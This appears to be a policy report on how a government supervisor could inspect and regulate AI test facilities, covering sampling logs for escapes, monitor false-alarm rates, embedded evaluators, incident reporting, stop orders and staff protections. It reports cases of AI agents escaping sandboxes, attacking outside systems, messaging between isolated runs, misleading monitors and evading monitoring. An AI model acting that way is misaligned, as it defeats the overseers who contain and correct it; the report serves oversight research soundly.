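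When the developer keeps the weights, cryptography can confirm part of the set-up remotely. Google DeepMind (2026) describes "double-blind" tests in which cryptographic evidence confirms that the evaluator cannot see the weights of Google's Gemini model and Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. An inspector could use similar evidence without learning either side's secrets, but this evidence would not show whether a nearby machine could reach the internet.

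Inspectors then repeat the isolation check and the imitation escape from the licence application, but on machines they pick at random and in a copy of a test currently in use. A demonstration network the operator prepared for the visit proves little. Inspectors should also start two separate runs and try to pass a message between them, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did.

The configuration records show whether the network was in the same condition last month. A program can compare the recorded network access with the authorised boundary for every run, so inspectors do not need to sample these records. Inspectors should also compare the operator's list of runs with the developer's count of how often the evaluator used its model. If the developer counted 5,000 sessions and the operator logged 4,800, the inspectors need to ask about the other 200. Logs of the models' actions take much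 longer to read, so inspectors will usually read only a sample.

Interviews can reveal habits that logs don't record, such as staff routinely ignoring an alarm. Inspectors should choose whom to interview, include junior staff and people who have recently left, and speak to them without a manager in the room. Employees may still be reluctant to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever happened in that case, employees need a legal right to discuss confidential matters with inspectors and protection from retaliation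 when they do.

If the inspectors find an immediate danger, they should phone the supervisor before writing their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting a company correct factual errors without giving it undue influence over the conclusions. It also recommends stating the conditions under which each finding holds and having the finding lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. For example, a finding that a test network is closed should lapse when the operator replaces the proxy or brings in a much more capable model. The report should also list anything the inspectors could not examine.

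### Visits and data feeds

An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can have the right engineers and records ready, but it can also fix or hide problems before they arrive. An unannounced visit gives a better picture of ordinary practice, but the inspectors may arrive when no test is running or when the only person who understands the network is on holiday. A supervisor could announce the long visit for a licence renewal and make shorter visits without warning in between.

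A data feed can cover the time between visits. The operator's system would automatically send the supervisor the isolation result for each run, the model version, any automatic stop and any monitor failure. The feed should leave out full logs, which would give thieves a single place to steal every client's secrets. A dishonest operator could send false data, so inspectors need to compare the feed with the machines when they visit.

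| Method | What it finds best | How it can fail | Demand on inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced visit | Poor procedures and missing records | The operator cleans up beforehand | Low |
| Unannounced visit | Everyday shortcuts | Nothing relevant is happening that day | Low, with some wasted trips |
| Data feed | A skipped check or an open connection | The operator sends false or incomplete data | Low once it works |
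| Resident inspector | Gradual changes and alarms that staff ignore | The inspector grows too close to the operator | High |

Inspections should start before a model is nearly ready for release. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The supervisor should make extra visits when a facility first runs a new model with reduced safeguards, when it makes major changes to its network, and when a serious incident occurs at any facility with similar equipment.

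### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at privately owned nuclear plants since the late 1970s. It normally posts at least two to each site and limits how many years they may stay there. The inspectors are government employees, and the company still runs the plant.

A resident inspector reads the control-room logs, attends planning meetings, walks through the plant and watches staff test safety equipment. The inspector also reads the company's own reports of faults and checks whether anyone has fixed them. Specialists visit to inspect areas such as fire protection, and the company regularly sends the NRC figures on the plant's performance. When inspectors find a more serious problem, the NRC inspects the plant more often.

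Federal rules require a nuclear plant's operator to provide resident inspectors with office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. AI companies have recently promised outside evaluators similar "employee-level access", but unlike nuclear plants, they can withdraw it if the relationship deteriorates.

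Inspectors who are always on site can still miss a fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors were on site. Resident inspectors can't look at everything, and they may come to accept the same explanations as the staff they see every day.

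At an AI facility, a resident inspector could read the next day's prompts and boundaries, repeat the isolation check, and watch the riskiest runs. Posting two residents at each of 20 facilities would take 40 people, more than inspecting every facility twice a year. The supervisor could instead post about ten residents across the five or so leading developers and rely on visits and data feeds elsewhere. A permanent office is also harder to defend in an American court than a visit, so the law could limit residents to periods when a facility is testing its most dangerous models.

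### How many runs to read

Suppose a facility has logged N runs, K of which contain an escape, and an inspector reads n of them at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one escape is:

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the inspector picks only harmless runs. When the sample is much larger than K, a simpler formula is close enough:

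P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

Anthropic's first review found 6 affected runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 would have had a 4% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, an inspector would have to read about 55,400 runs, or 39% of the total. At 20 minutes each, that would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

At AISI, 10 of 122 runs went out of bounds. An inspector could have read a random sample of 30 runs in 10 hours, and the sample would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10. The inspector would also have had to recognise that the run went out of bounds. If they recognised each such run only 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one would fall to about 90%.

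Looking for the fault that makes escapes possible is therefore much easier than looking for escapes. Irregular's open connection existed whether or not a model used it. If 1% of a facility's runs had such a connection, a random check of 300 runs would have a 95% chance of finding one. A program could check every run if the records were accurate.

When inspectors have to read logs themselves, they can improve on a purely random sample. They should read at least one run from every test scenario, because one bad scenario can account for many escapes. They should also favour runs with unusual network traffic and very long runs, since the attacks at Irregular usually started after hundreds of steps. Some of the sample should still be random, to catch unexpected problems and to keep the operator from predicting which runs the inspectors will read.

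### Why automated flags don't settle the matter

An AI monitor can read every log, but it will flag some harmless ones. Suppose it catches 99% of escapes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. On Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would be expected to produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs with an escape | about 6 | almost none |
| 141,000 harmless runs | 1,410 | 139,590 |

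Only about 1 flag in 240 would point to a real escape. Checking the flags at 20 minutes each would take roughly 470 hours, or about two and a half weeks for a team of five. That is far less work than reading 55,400 runs. However, a team that had already dismissed 200 false alarms might easily dismiss the next flag too, even if it pointed to a real escape.

A second monitor could reduce the work. If it also had a 1% false-alarm rate and made its mistakes independently, both monitors would flag only about 14 of the same harmless runs. But two monitors often make the same mistakes. Mythos 5's reasoning, which misled one of Anthropic's monitors, could also have misled a second monitor that read it. The second monitor should therefore examine different evidence, such as network traffic.

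The 99% detection rate is also only an assumption. If the monitor caught only 1% of escapes, it would have about a 6% chance of flagging any of the six and would still raise about 1,400 false alarms, so an inspector would see almost the same number of flags. Inspectors have to plant imitation escapes to measure the detection rate, because reading a sample of the unflagged runs gives only a rough check. If they read 1,000 unflagged runs and found no escapes, as many as 400 could still plausibly remain among the rest.

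### What embedded assessors have found

The best evidence about what outsiders can find inside an AI company comes from METR. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to stress-test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the company supplied their devices, which never left the premises.

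Within three weeks, METR found several ways agents could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring or exceeded their permissions. It also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. An inspector should therefore ask what share of activity a monitor covers before asking how well it works. In March, a METR staff member had also found new vulnerabilities during three weeks of testing some of Anthropic's monitoring. Small teams with real access can evidently find faults that the companies have missed.

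OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The Straits Times reports that they expect future exercises to be more open. A supervisor would need the full report and a second visit to test the repairs.

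The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was even more rushed. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of METR's report, which says that two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had only two days at first, and OpenAI later invited them back twice. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt said these agents' work was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The team still established much of what the public knows about how the agents under investigation cooperated. But a supervisor looking into a serious incident shouldn't have to rely on repeated invitations.

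OpenAI's November agreements provide for longer assessments. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developer. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, ITPro reports.

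Apollo's terms show how a company can limit what assessors publish without controlling their conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

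Anthropic has gone further, at least on paper. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and on 15 October it announced that six METR staff had received company hardware, office space and employee-level access. METR can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can redact a few categories such as customer data and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators get less. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that SecureBio, for example, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

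| Arrangement | Team and time | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Remote access | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post |
| Hugging Face investigation, summer 2026 | Three people, six days on site | OpenAI could redact; METR said whether redactions mattered |
| Monitoring exercise at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Two people, three weeks | Broad summary only; no independent disclosure of redactions |
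| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Redactions of confidential material; Apollo can explain their effect |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people | No prior approval; redactions in a few categories |

METR (2026) disclosed the June terms in the post, so the comparison shows a real improvement in a few months. The teams are still small. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. His objection is stronger for a whole company than for one test facility, where two or three people could check the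 network in a few days.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and runs a joint business group with it. These ties would give a supervisor good reason not to use Accenture as its inspector at Anthropic.

Inspectors can be a security risk too. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Keeping inspection devices on the premises is therefore a reasonable precaution. But a company-owned device may let the company see what an inspector searches for, so the supervisor should supply its own device and leave it in a sealed cabinet at the facility.

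### Access, evidence and levels of assurance

Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) after leading companies had promised to let evaluators in. The article discusses how to make the evaluators' results useful. An inspector with a desk, a badge and a login might still learn only what the staff chose to explain. Access becomes evidence when the inspector uses it to check a specific claim, records the method, and gives someone else enough detail to repeat the check.

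*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation rather than mainly a particular system.

AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for advanced AI generally. The paper's near-term goal for the leading developers is AAL-2, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

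A facility inspection covers less ground than a company audit, so it can reach firm conclusions on some points sooner. Inspectors who use their own program to find a route to the internet don't have to trust the operator about that finding, but they may have to rely on the operator to learn whether anyone deleted a log before they arrived. A single grade for the whole inspection would hide this difference, so inspectors should report which findings come from their own measurements, which from a client or other outsider, and which only from the operator.

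### Notice and preservation of evidence

The supervisor needs to learn of an escape quickly enough to warn other facilities. The NRC requires nuclear plants to report emergencies within an hour and many less serious events within four or eight hours, with a written report later. An AI operator could phone the supervisor within four hours of first suspecting that a model had reached a system outside its boundary, name the affected runs and systems within 72 hours, and send a full account within 30 days.

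The reporting deadline has to run from when an incident is first suspected, because finding the cause can take weeks. It should also apply to clients. Anthropic found its first incidents on 23 and 24 July but did not tell Irregular until 27 July. A four-hour deadline would have let a supervisor warn Irregular and its other clients about three days sooner. Such a short deadline will produce some false alarms, so operators should be able to withdraw a report without penalty.

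Staff should first cut the agents' connection to the outside world, then copy the machines' memory before switching anything off. They also need to keep the disks, prompts, network records and exact model versions. If the agents have left messages or accounts on public websites, staff should copy these before the sites remove them. Staff can cancel stolen passwords immediately but should keep a record of which ones the agents used.

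An investigation needs more than logs. METR proposes that independent investigators also rerun the models in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An outside evaluator will not usually have the training data, so the supervisor must also order the developer to preserve the evidence it holds. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first.

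### Partial and full stop orders

A stop order should cover every run that shares the fault and as few others as possible. At Irregular, the order would have covered all runs on the open network, even for clients whose models had not attacked anyone. At OpenAI, the flaw was in software that other facilities might use, so the supervisor would have needed to stop runs behind that software there too, until the operators could protect themselves.

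| What the inspectors find | What should stop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| A failed or missing isolation check on one range | Runs on that range | Other work |
| A fault in equipment or software that several ranges share | Every run that depends on it, including at other facilities | Runs that do not use it |
| An escape with an unknown cause, or a failure of the main monitor | All runs in which a model uses tools | Remote questioning of models without tools |
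| False records or obstruction of inspectors | All runs | Security and notice to victims |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an order effective immediately when public safety requires it, and the company can challenge it afterwards. A supervisor of AI facilities could have the same power. An inspector would phone a public official, who would issue the order and send written reasons within a day. The order should expire after perhaps 14 days unless the supervisor renews it, so that a business does not stay closed only because an overworked office has not reviewed its case.

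Some staff must stay on even when a facility is ordered to stop all its work, because it may still hold model weights, unpublished software flaws and evidence that need protection. The order should specify which staff and systems must keep working and who pays the staff.

### Conditions for restart

Before tests resume, the operator should explain what caused the fault, fix it and search past runs for the same fault. An outsider must then test the fix. OpenAI said it had fixed its monitoring flaws, and that may be correct, but METR and Redwood had not checked the claim, so it would not be enough for a restart.

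The operator can restart in stages. It might begin with a public model with its safeguards on, continue with an unreleased model, and only then switch the safeguards off. At each stage, inspectors would repeat the isolation check and plant another imitation escape. If nobody can find the cause of the fault, the supervisor might allow a restart under tighter limits, such as no internet access, because an unexplained fault could otherwise keep a useful facility closed forever.

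The NRC set up a special panel and a list of conditions for the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which stayed shut for about two years. When it restarted in 2004, the NRC required independent assessments of its operations and safety culture every year for five years. A two-year closure would be far too long for an ordinary network fault, but the later assessments are worth copying because an operator's good behavior under close scrutiny may not last after the inspectors leave.

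### Penalties that do not discourage reporting

Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search its old logs. If a law had punished every escape equally, the company would have had a good reason not to look. The law should therefore reserve its heaviest penalties for skipping a required check, hiding an escape or falsifying a record. An operator that followed the standard and reported the escape promptly should normally pay only for the investigation and any harm to victims.

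In American aviation, pilots and other workers who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. A supervisor of AI facilities would have to publish equally clear limits, or careless operators could escape punishment by confessing late.

A fine has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose an operator could keep a $500,000 contract by skipping a check, and inspectors would discover this one time in five. The fine would have to exceed $2.5 million ($500,000 divided by 0.2). That would bankrupt some evaluators and barely affect a large developer. Losing permission to run reduced-safeguard tests may deter both more effectively than the statutory fines now available.

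### Custody when a facility closes

An evaluator that is running out of money may lose its security staff before it deletes its clients' models, and its creditors might try to sell the servers. Every licence should therefore include a closure plan that lists each copy of a model, each set of test answers and each unpublished software flaw, and names a person responsible for returning or destroying each item.

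If the operator encrypts the weights it stores, it can make them unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. The developer and an inspector should both witness the destruction, and the operator must prove that it holds no unencrypted copy. If investigators still need a model, another licensed facility can hold the sealed copy until the investigation ends, without gaining the right to run it.

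An AI licence could require an operator to set aside money for the guards and the transfer, perhaps three months of security costs, much as the NRC requires the owners of nuclear plants to guarantee money for dismantling them. In the United States, bankruptcy halts most legal actions against a company but generally not a government's enforcement of safety rules. The supervisor could therefore still insist on the closure plan, although it would have trouble collecting money the operator no longer had.

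A developer's own facility may be the only place equipped to hold the company's newest model, and moving the model in a hurry could be more dangerous than leaving it there. So the supervisor would usually do better to stop the tests, keep the company's security team in place and station inspectors on site.

### Delayed tests and reserve capacity

When a facility closes, models that should be tested there may have to wait. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July after incidents involving Claude. By 31 August it had resumed external testing with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Outside evaluators get so little notice before a release that a two-week stop could use up all of it. The developer would then have to delay the release, find another evaluator or go ahead with less evidence.

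Spare capacity would make this choice easier. If one of m equally sized facilities closes, the rest can take over its work only if the facilities were using no more than (m − 1)/m of their total capacity. With five facilities, that is 80%. For example, if five facilities can do 25 tests a month in total, the four left after a closure can do 20. If clients need 23, the backlog will grow by three tests a month.

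The spare facilities must be ready in advance, with trained staff, agreements with developers about access to models, and a licence for the same kinds of test as the main facility. Evaluators should also store their tests in a form that another facility can run. Some of the spare facilities should use different software from the main one, because a flaw like the one in OpenAI's proxy could otherwise force the main facility and its replacement to close on the same day.

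Without spare ranges for urgent tests, a supervisor will be tempted to leave a faulty facility open. Operators have little reason to pay for empty ranges, so the levy on developers would probably have to fund them. A government facility could provide some of the reserve, but it might be unavailable too, as AISI's pause on its highest-risk cyber tests shows. When the spare ranges aren't needed for urgent tests, evaluators could use them for research, training and routine tests that can wait.

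## What outside supervision cannot establish

A supervisor with honest inspectors and spare ranges can still be wrong about a facility. Much of its evidence comes from the operator, it has few experts, and the test set-up it inspected last month may no longer exist. Even if the facility is secure, its tests may poorly predict what a model will do elsewhere.

### Evidence the operator controls

*Frontier AI Auditing* starts from the problem that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. It says that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny in several respects than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. A right of entry would help, but a supervisor would still learn about most runs from the operator's logs.

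A model's design also affects how much an inspector can learn from its logs. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's researchers used this text to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that some AI company staff spent the summer discussing more opaque models that would reason for longer but write down fewer steps. In September, the news site The Information claimed that Astra already revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that reporting "confused", but he also worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If more opaque models become common, an inspector would learn less from a facility's logs, even if they were complete.

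Mikita Balesni, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed that companies agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't see. That would be the best remedy, but it needs every leading developer to take part. A supervisor acting alone can still give more weight to evidence that doesn't pass through the model, such as network traffic.

Companies also limit what they show invited outsiders. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR but excludes model architectures, because it considers the risk of a leak too high. That is a reasonable commercial worry, but the exclusion could prevent an evaluator from finding out why a new model's logs contain so little.

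Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), leaves this open and acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The money could pay for many more evaluators, but a supervisor would still need its own power to see what the company leaves out.

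### The PIP breast implants

About 300,000 women received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. Under European law, a private certifier called a notified body checked the company's quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland to do it. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff had hidden the evidence from TÜV's auditors.

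TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times in about ten years and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. French regulators exposed the fraud in 2010 after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine records and devices, though they had to act on signs of a violation. Some French courts still found TÜV negligent. EU law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

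The operator of an AI facility could deceive an inspector even more easily than PIP did. PIP had to hide drums of silicone, while an operator can change a network setting in seconds and change it back when the inspector leaves. The known escapes of 2026 involved no comparable fraud, but a supervisor has to allow for it. Suppliers' invoices could have exposed PIP, and the developer's count of sessions could expose runs missing from an AI facility's records. The cloud provider's traffic records would add another check. These checks fail if the developer is also the operator and owns the servers, because one company then holds all the records.

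### Whether staff can speak to outsiders

Interviews can fill the gaps in the records only if employees feel safe talking. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

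OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. On 1 October, it first said the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. A week later, it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement: "These decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out."

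The investigation concerned a suspected leak about the design of OpenAI's models. Hindustan Times reports that security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had helped METR read the Hugging Face logs, of the leak. Greenblatt denies it, and all three employees deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

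Wang's account differs from the other two. She says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, though she had asked the company months earlier to remove her access. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for her dismissal unclear.

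The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and they say they never received a written explanation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. That has not happened; METR was among the assessors OpenAI announced in November.

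Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If she is right, an inspector who interviews employees and hears no complaints can't tell whether they are satisfied or afraid. The dismissals could frighten employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because employees don't know which conversations would put their own jobs at risk.

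Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. A supervisor should also run its own secure channel, so that nobody needs a private messaging app. Legal protection has to cover staff who talk to any private body that inspects for the supervisor. California's SB 53 protects some employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about catastrophic risks, but not those who talk to a private evaluator such as METR. An operator that dismisses someone who has spoken to an inspector should have to give the supervisor written reasons.

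### Too few experts

It is hard to establish how many experts governments have. The Next Web says CAISI, the US testing centre, has "fewer than 200 staff" in one passage and "200-odd" in another, without giving a source. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the centre in its 2026 budget. At $300,000 per person, that would pay for about 33 people, so either the reported headcount is too high or other budgets pay for most of the staff. AISI, its British counterpart, gave firmer figures in 2025 of more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding.

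Staff at both institutes are already busy with other work. CAISI alone has completed more than 40 model evaluations. An established system of supervision can have far more staff. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) puts the number of American bank examiners at more than 60,000 in 2022. A supervisor of test facilities would need only a few dozen inspectors, but each would have to understand networks, hacking and AI agents well enough to challenge the people who build them.

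Governments can also lose the experts they recruit. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to lead CAISI. The White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic. Keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic would have dealt with a conflict of interest without losing his expertise.

Higher pay would help a supervisor recruit, but the supervisor can also make operators do more of the preparation. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulated companies often have to set up compliance departments, which produce regular data and explain the business to officials. A facility could name one engineer to do this. The supervisor would still need enough expertise to notice when the engineer's explanation was wrong.

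### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing employees to do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. They acted on the FAA's behalf but stayed on Boeing's payroll, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of them. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing originally presented MCAS to the FAA as a limited addition to an existing system. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and increased the distance it could move part of the tail each time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA engineers had not fully understood the system when they certified the plane.

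Congressional investigators found that several people working for the FAA inside Boeing knew about a worrying simulator result but did not tell the agency. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA therefore missed both a change to the design and the pressure on the people who should have reported it. A supervisor of AI facilities could easily miss a similar change. AISI kept an old judgement about internet access while the models became more capable, which required no deception. Requiring approval for important changes would not be enough, because the operator decides what to report as important. Inspectors also need to check for themselves that the network matches the licensed design.

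The pressure on Boeing's representatives would be less of a problem if inspectors never worked for the operator. But a supervisor without enough engineers will be tempted to let operators certify themselves, as the FAA did with Boeing. If it has to delegate, it should delegate only routine checks to the operator's staff and decide anything new itself.

### Tests that change faster than inspections

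If each test takes three days, about as long as Irregular's clients will usually wait, a single range could host about 60 tests between inspections six months apart. Each test might use a different model, tools and network, so a setup that an inspector approved could be gone within three days.

More frequent visits would not solve this, because a supervisor would need someone at every range almost every day. Instead, the supervisor could record a digital fingerprint of the standard set-up it has approved. The system would then start a run only if the fingerprint still matched or someone with authority had approved the new version. This and an isolation check before each run would catch most accidental changes without waiting for an inspector.

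This fingerprint would not show whether a new model was more likely to escape from the same set-up. Testing an earlier version of the model could give the supervisor more time to find out. UK AISI once considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and are similar enough to the version the developer will release, but it noted that nobody had worked out how to define "similar enough". A small difference could matter a great deal for containment if the final model had learned a hacking skill that the proxy lacked. A proxy can help inspectors find faults in the facility early, but the operator should still begin cautiously with the final model.

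### Facilities and owners abroad

A supervisor usually has no powers outside its own country, but a facility's work can involve several countries. Irregular, for example, is an Israeli start-up whose known clients are American. When one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, Australia could investigate the break-in, but its officials had no right to enter OpenAI's facility. An operator can also rent servers in one country, employ staff in another and have an owner in a third. The owner might order staff to delete records before the supervisor can get help from a foreign court.

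Medicine regulators have partly solved the problem of inspecting foreign factories by controlling access to their markets. Under a 2012 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep out a drug if the foreign factory that made it delays or refuses an inspection. An AI supervisor could similarly refuse to accept test results from a foreign facility that kept its inspectors out. This would work if the developer needed those results for a regulator or a government customer, but it would not affect tests the developer ran only for its own use.

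Inspections abroad are also often weaker. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office found that the FDA gave foreign drug factories up to 12 weeks' notice, while its domestic inspections were almost always unannounced. Local inspectors can arrive sooner. American and European drug regulators now rely on many of each other's factory inspections, and governments could make a similar agreement for AI facilities. They would first have to agree on a standard and trust each other with unreleased models and unpublished software flaws, which will be hard for countries that see AI as a national security matter.

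Until then, a supervisor can use its power over domestic companies. It could forbid a domestic developer to send a dangerous model to a facility unless the facility admits inspectors and keeps copies of its records where the supervisor can obtain them. A developer based abroad could ignore the rule, and some operators might move to a country without one.

### A sound facility and a sound result

A perfectly isolated test can still give the wrong answer about a model. Inspectors can confirm that the model had no route to the internet, that the logs are complete, and that the named version of the model was the one tested. But these checks can't settle the scientific question of whether the test predicts what the model will do for millions of users, or for one skilled criminal.

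*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of hacking questions correctly, it will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. But real tasks do not come from that set, and people may get much better results with other tools or methods.

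A test in which the model fails is even harder to interpret. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain system on each independent attempt. It has a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts at the facility, but a criminal who could make 100 attempts would have more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if the facility ran all 20 attempts faultlessly, a report that the model "could not" break in would be badly misleading.

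Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as evaluators move from one model to a system and then to several agents, because each step adds sources of variation. Apollo Research (2026) argues that agents are harder to predict because they choose their own strategies. Models may also act differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

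Evaluators can also test only for dangers they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests banks took before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Evaluations can still be informative. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue long-term goals of their own. Such a claim is more convincing when different teams reach it with different methods. Evaluators should report how many attempts they made and which tools the model had, then compare their predictions with what happens after release. Under a stricter rule, the developer would have to justify the assumptions that link the test to real use, and withhold the model if it couldn't justify them.

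A supervisor can check whether a facility contained a test, and should keep that finding separate from any judgement about whether the model is safe. If a developer advertises that its model "passed in a licensed facility", customers may think the government has found the model safe, so the licence should forbid that wording.

### What approval takes for granted

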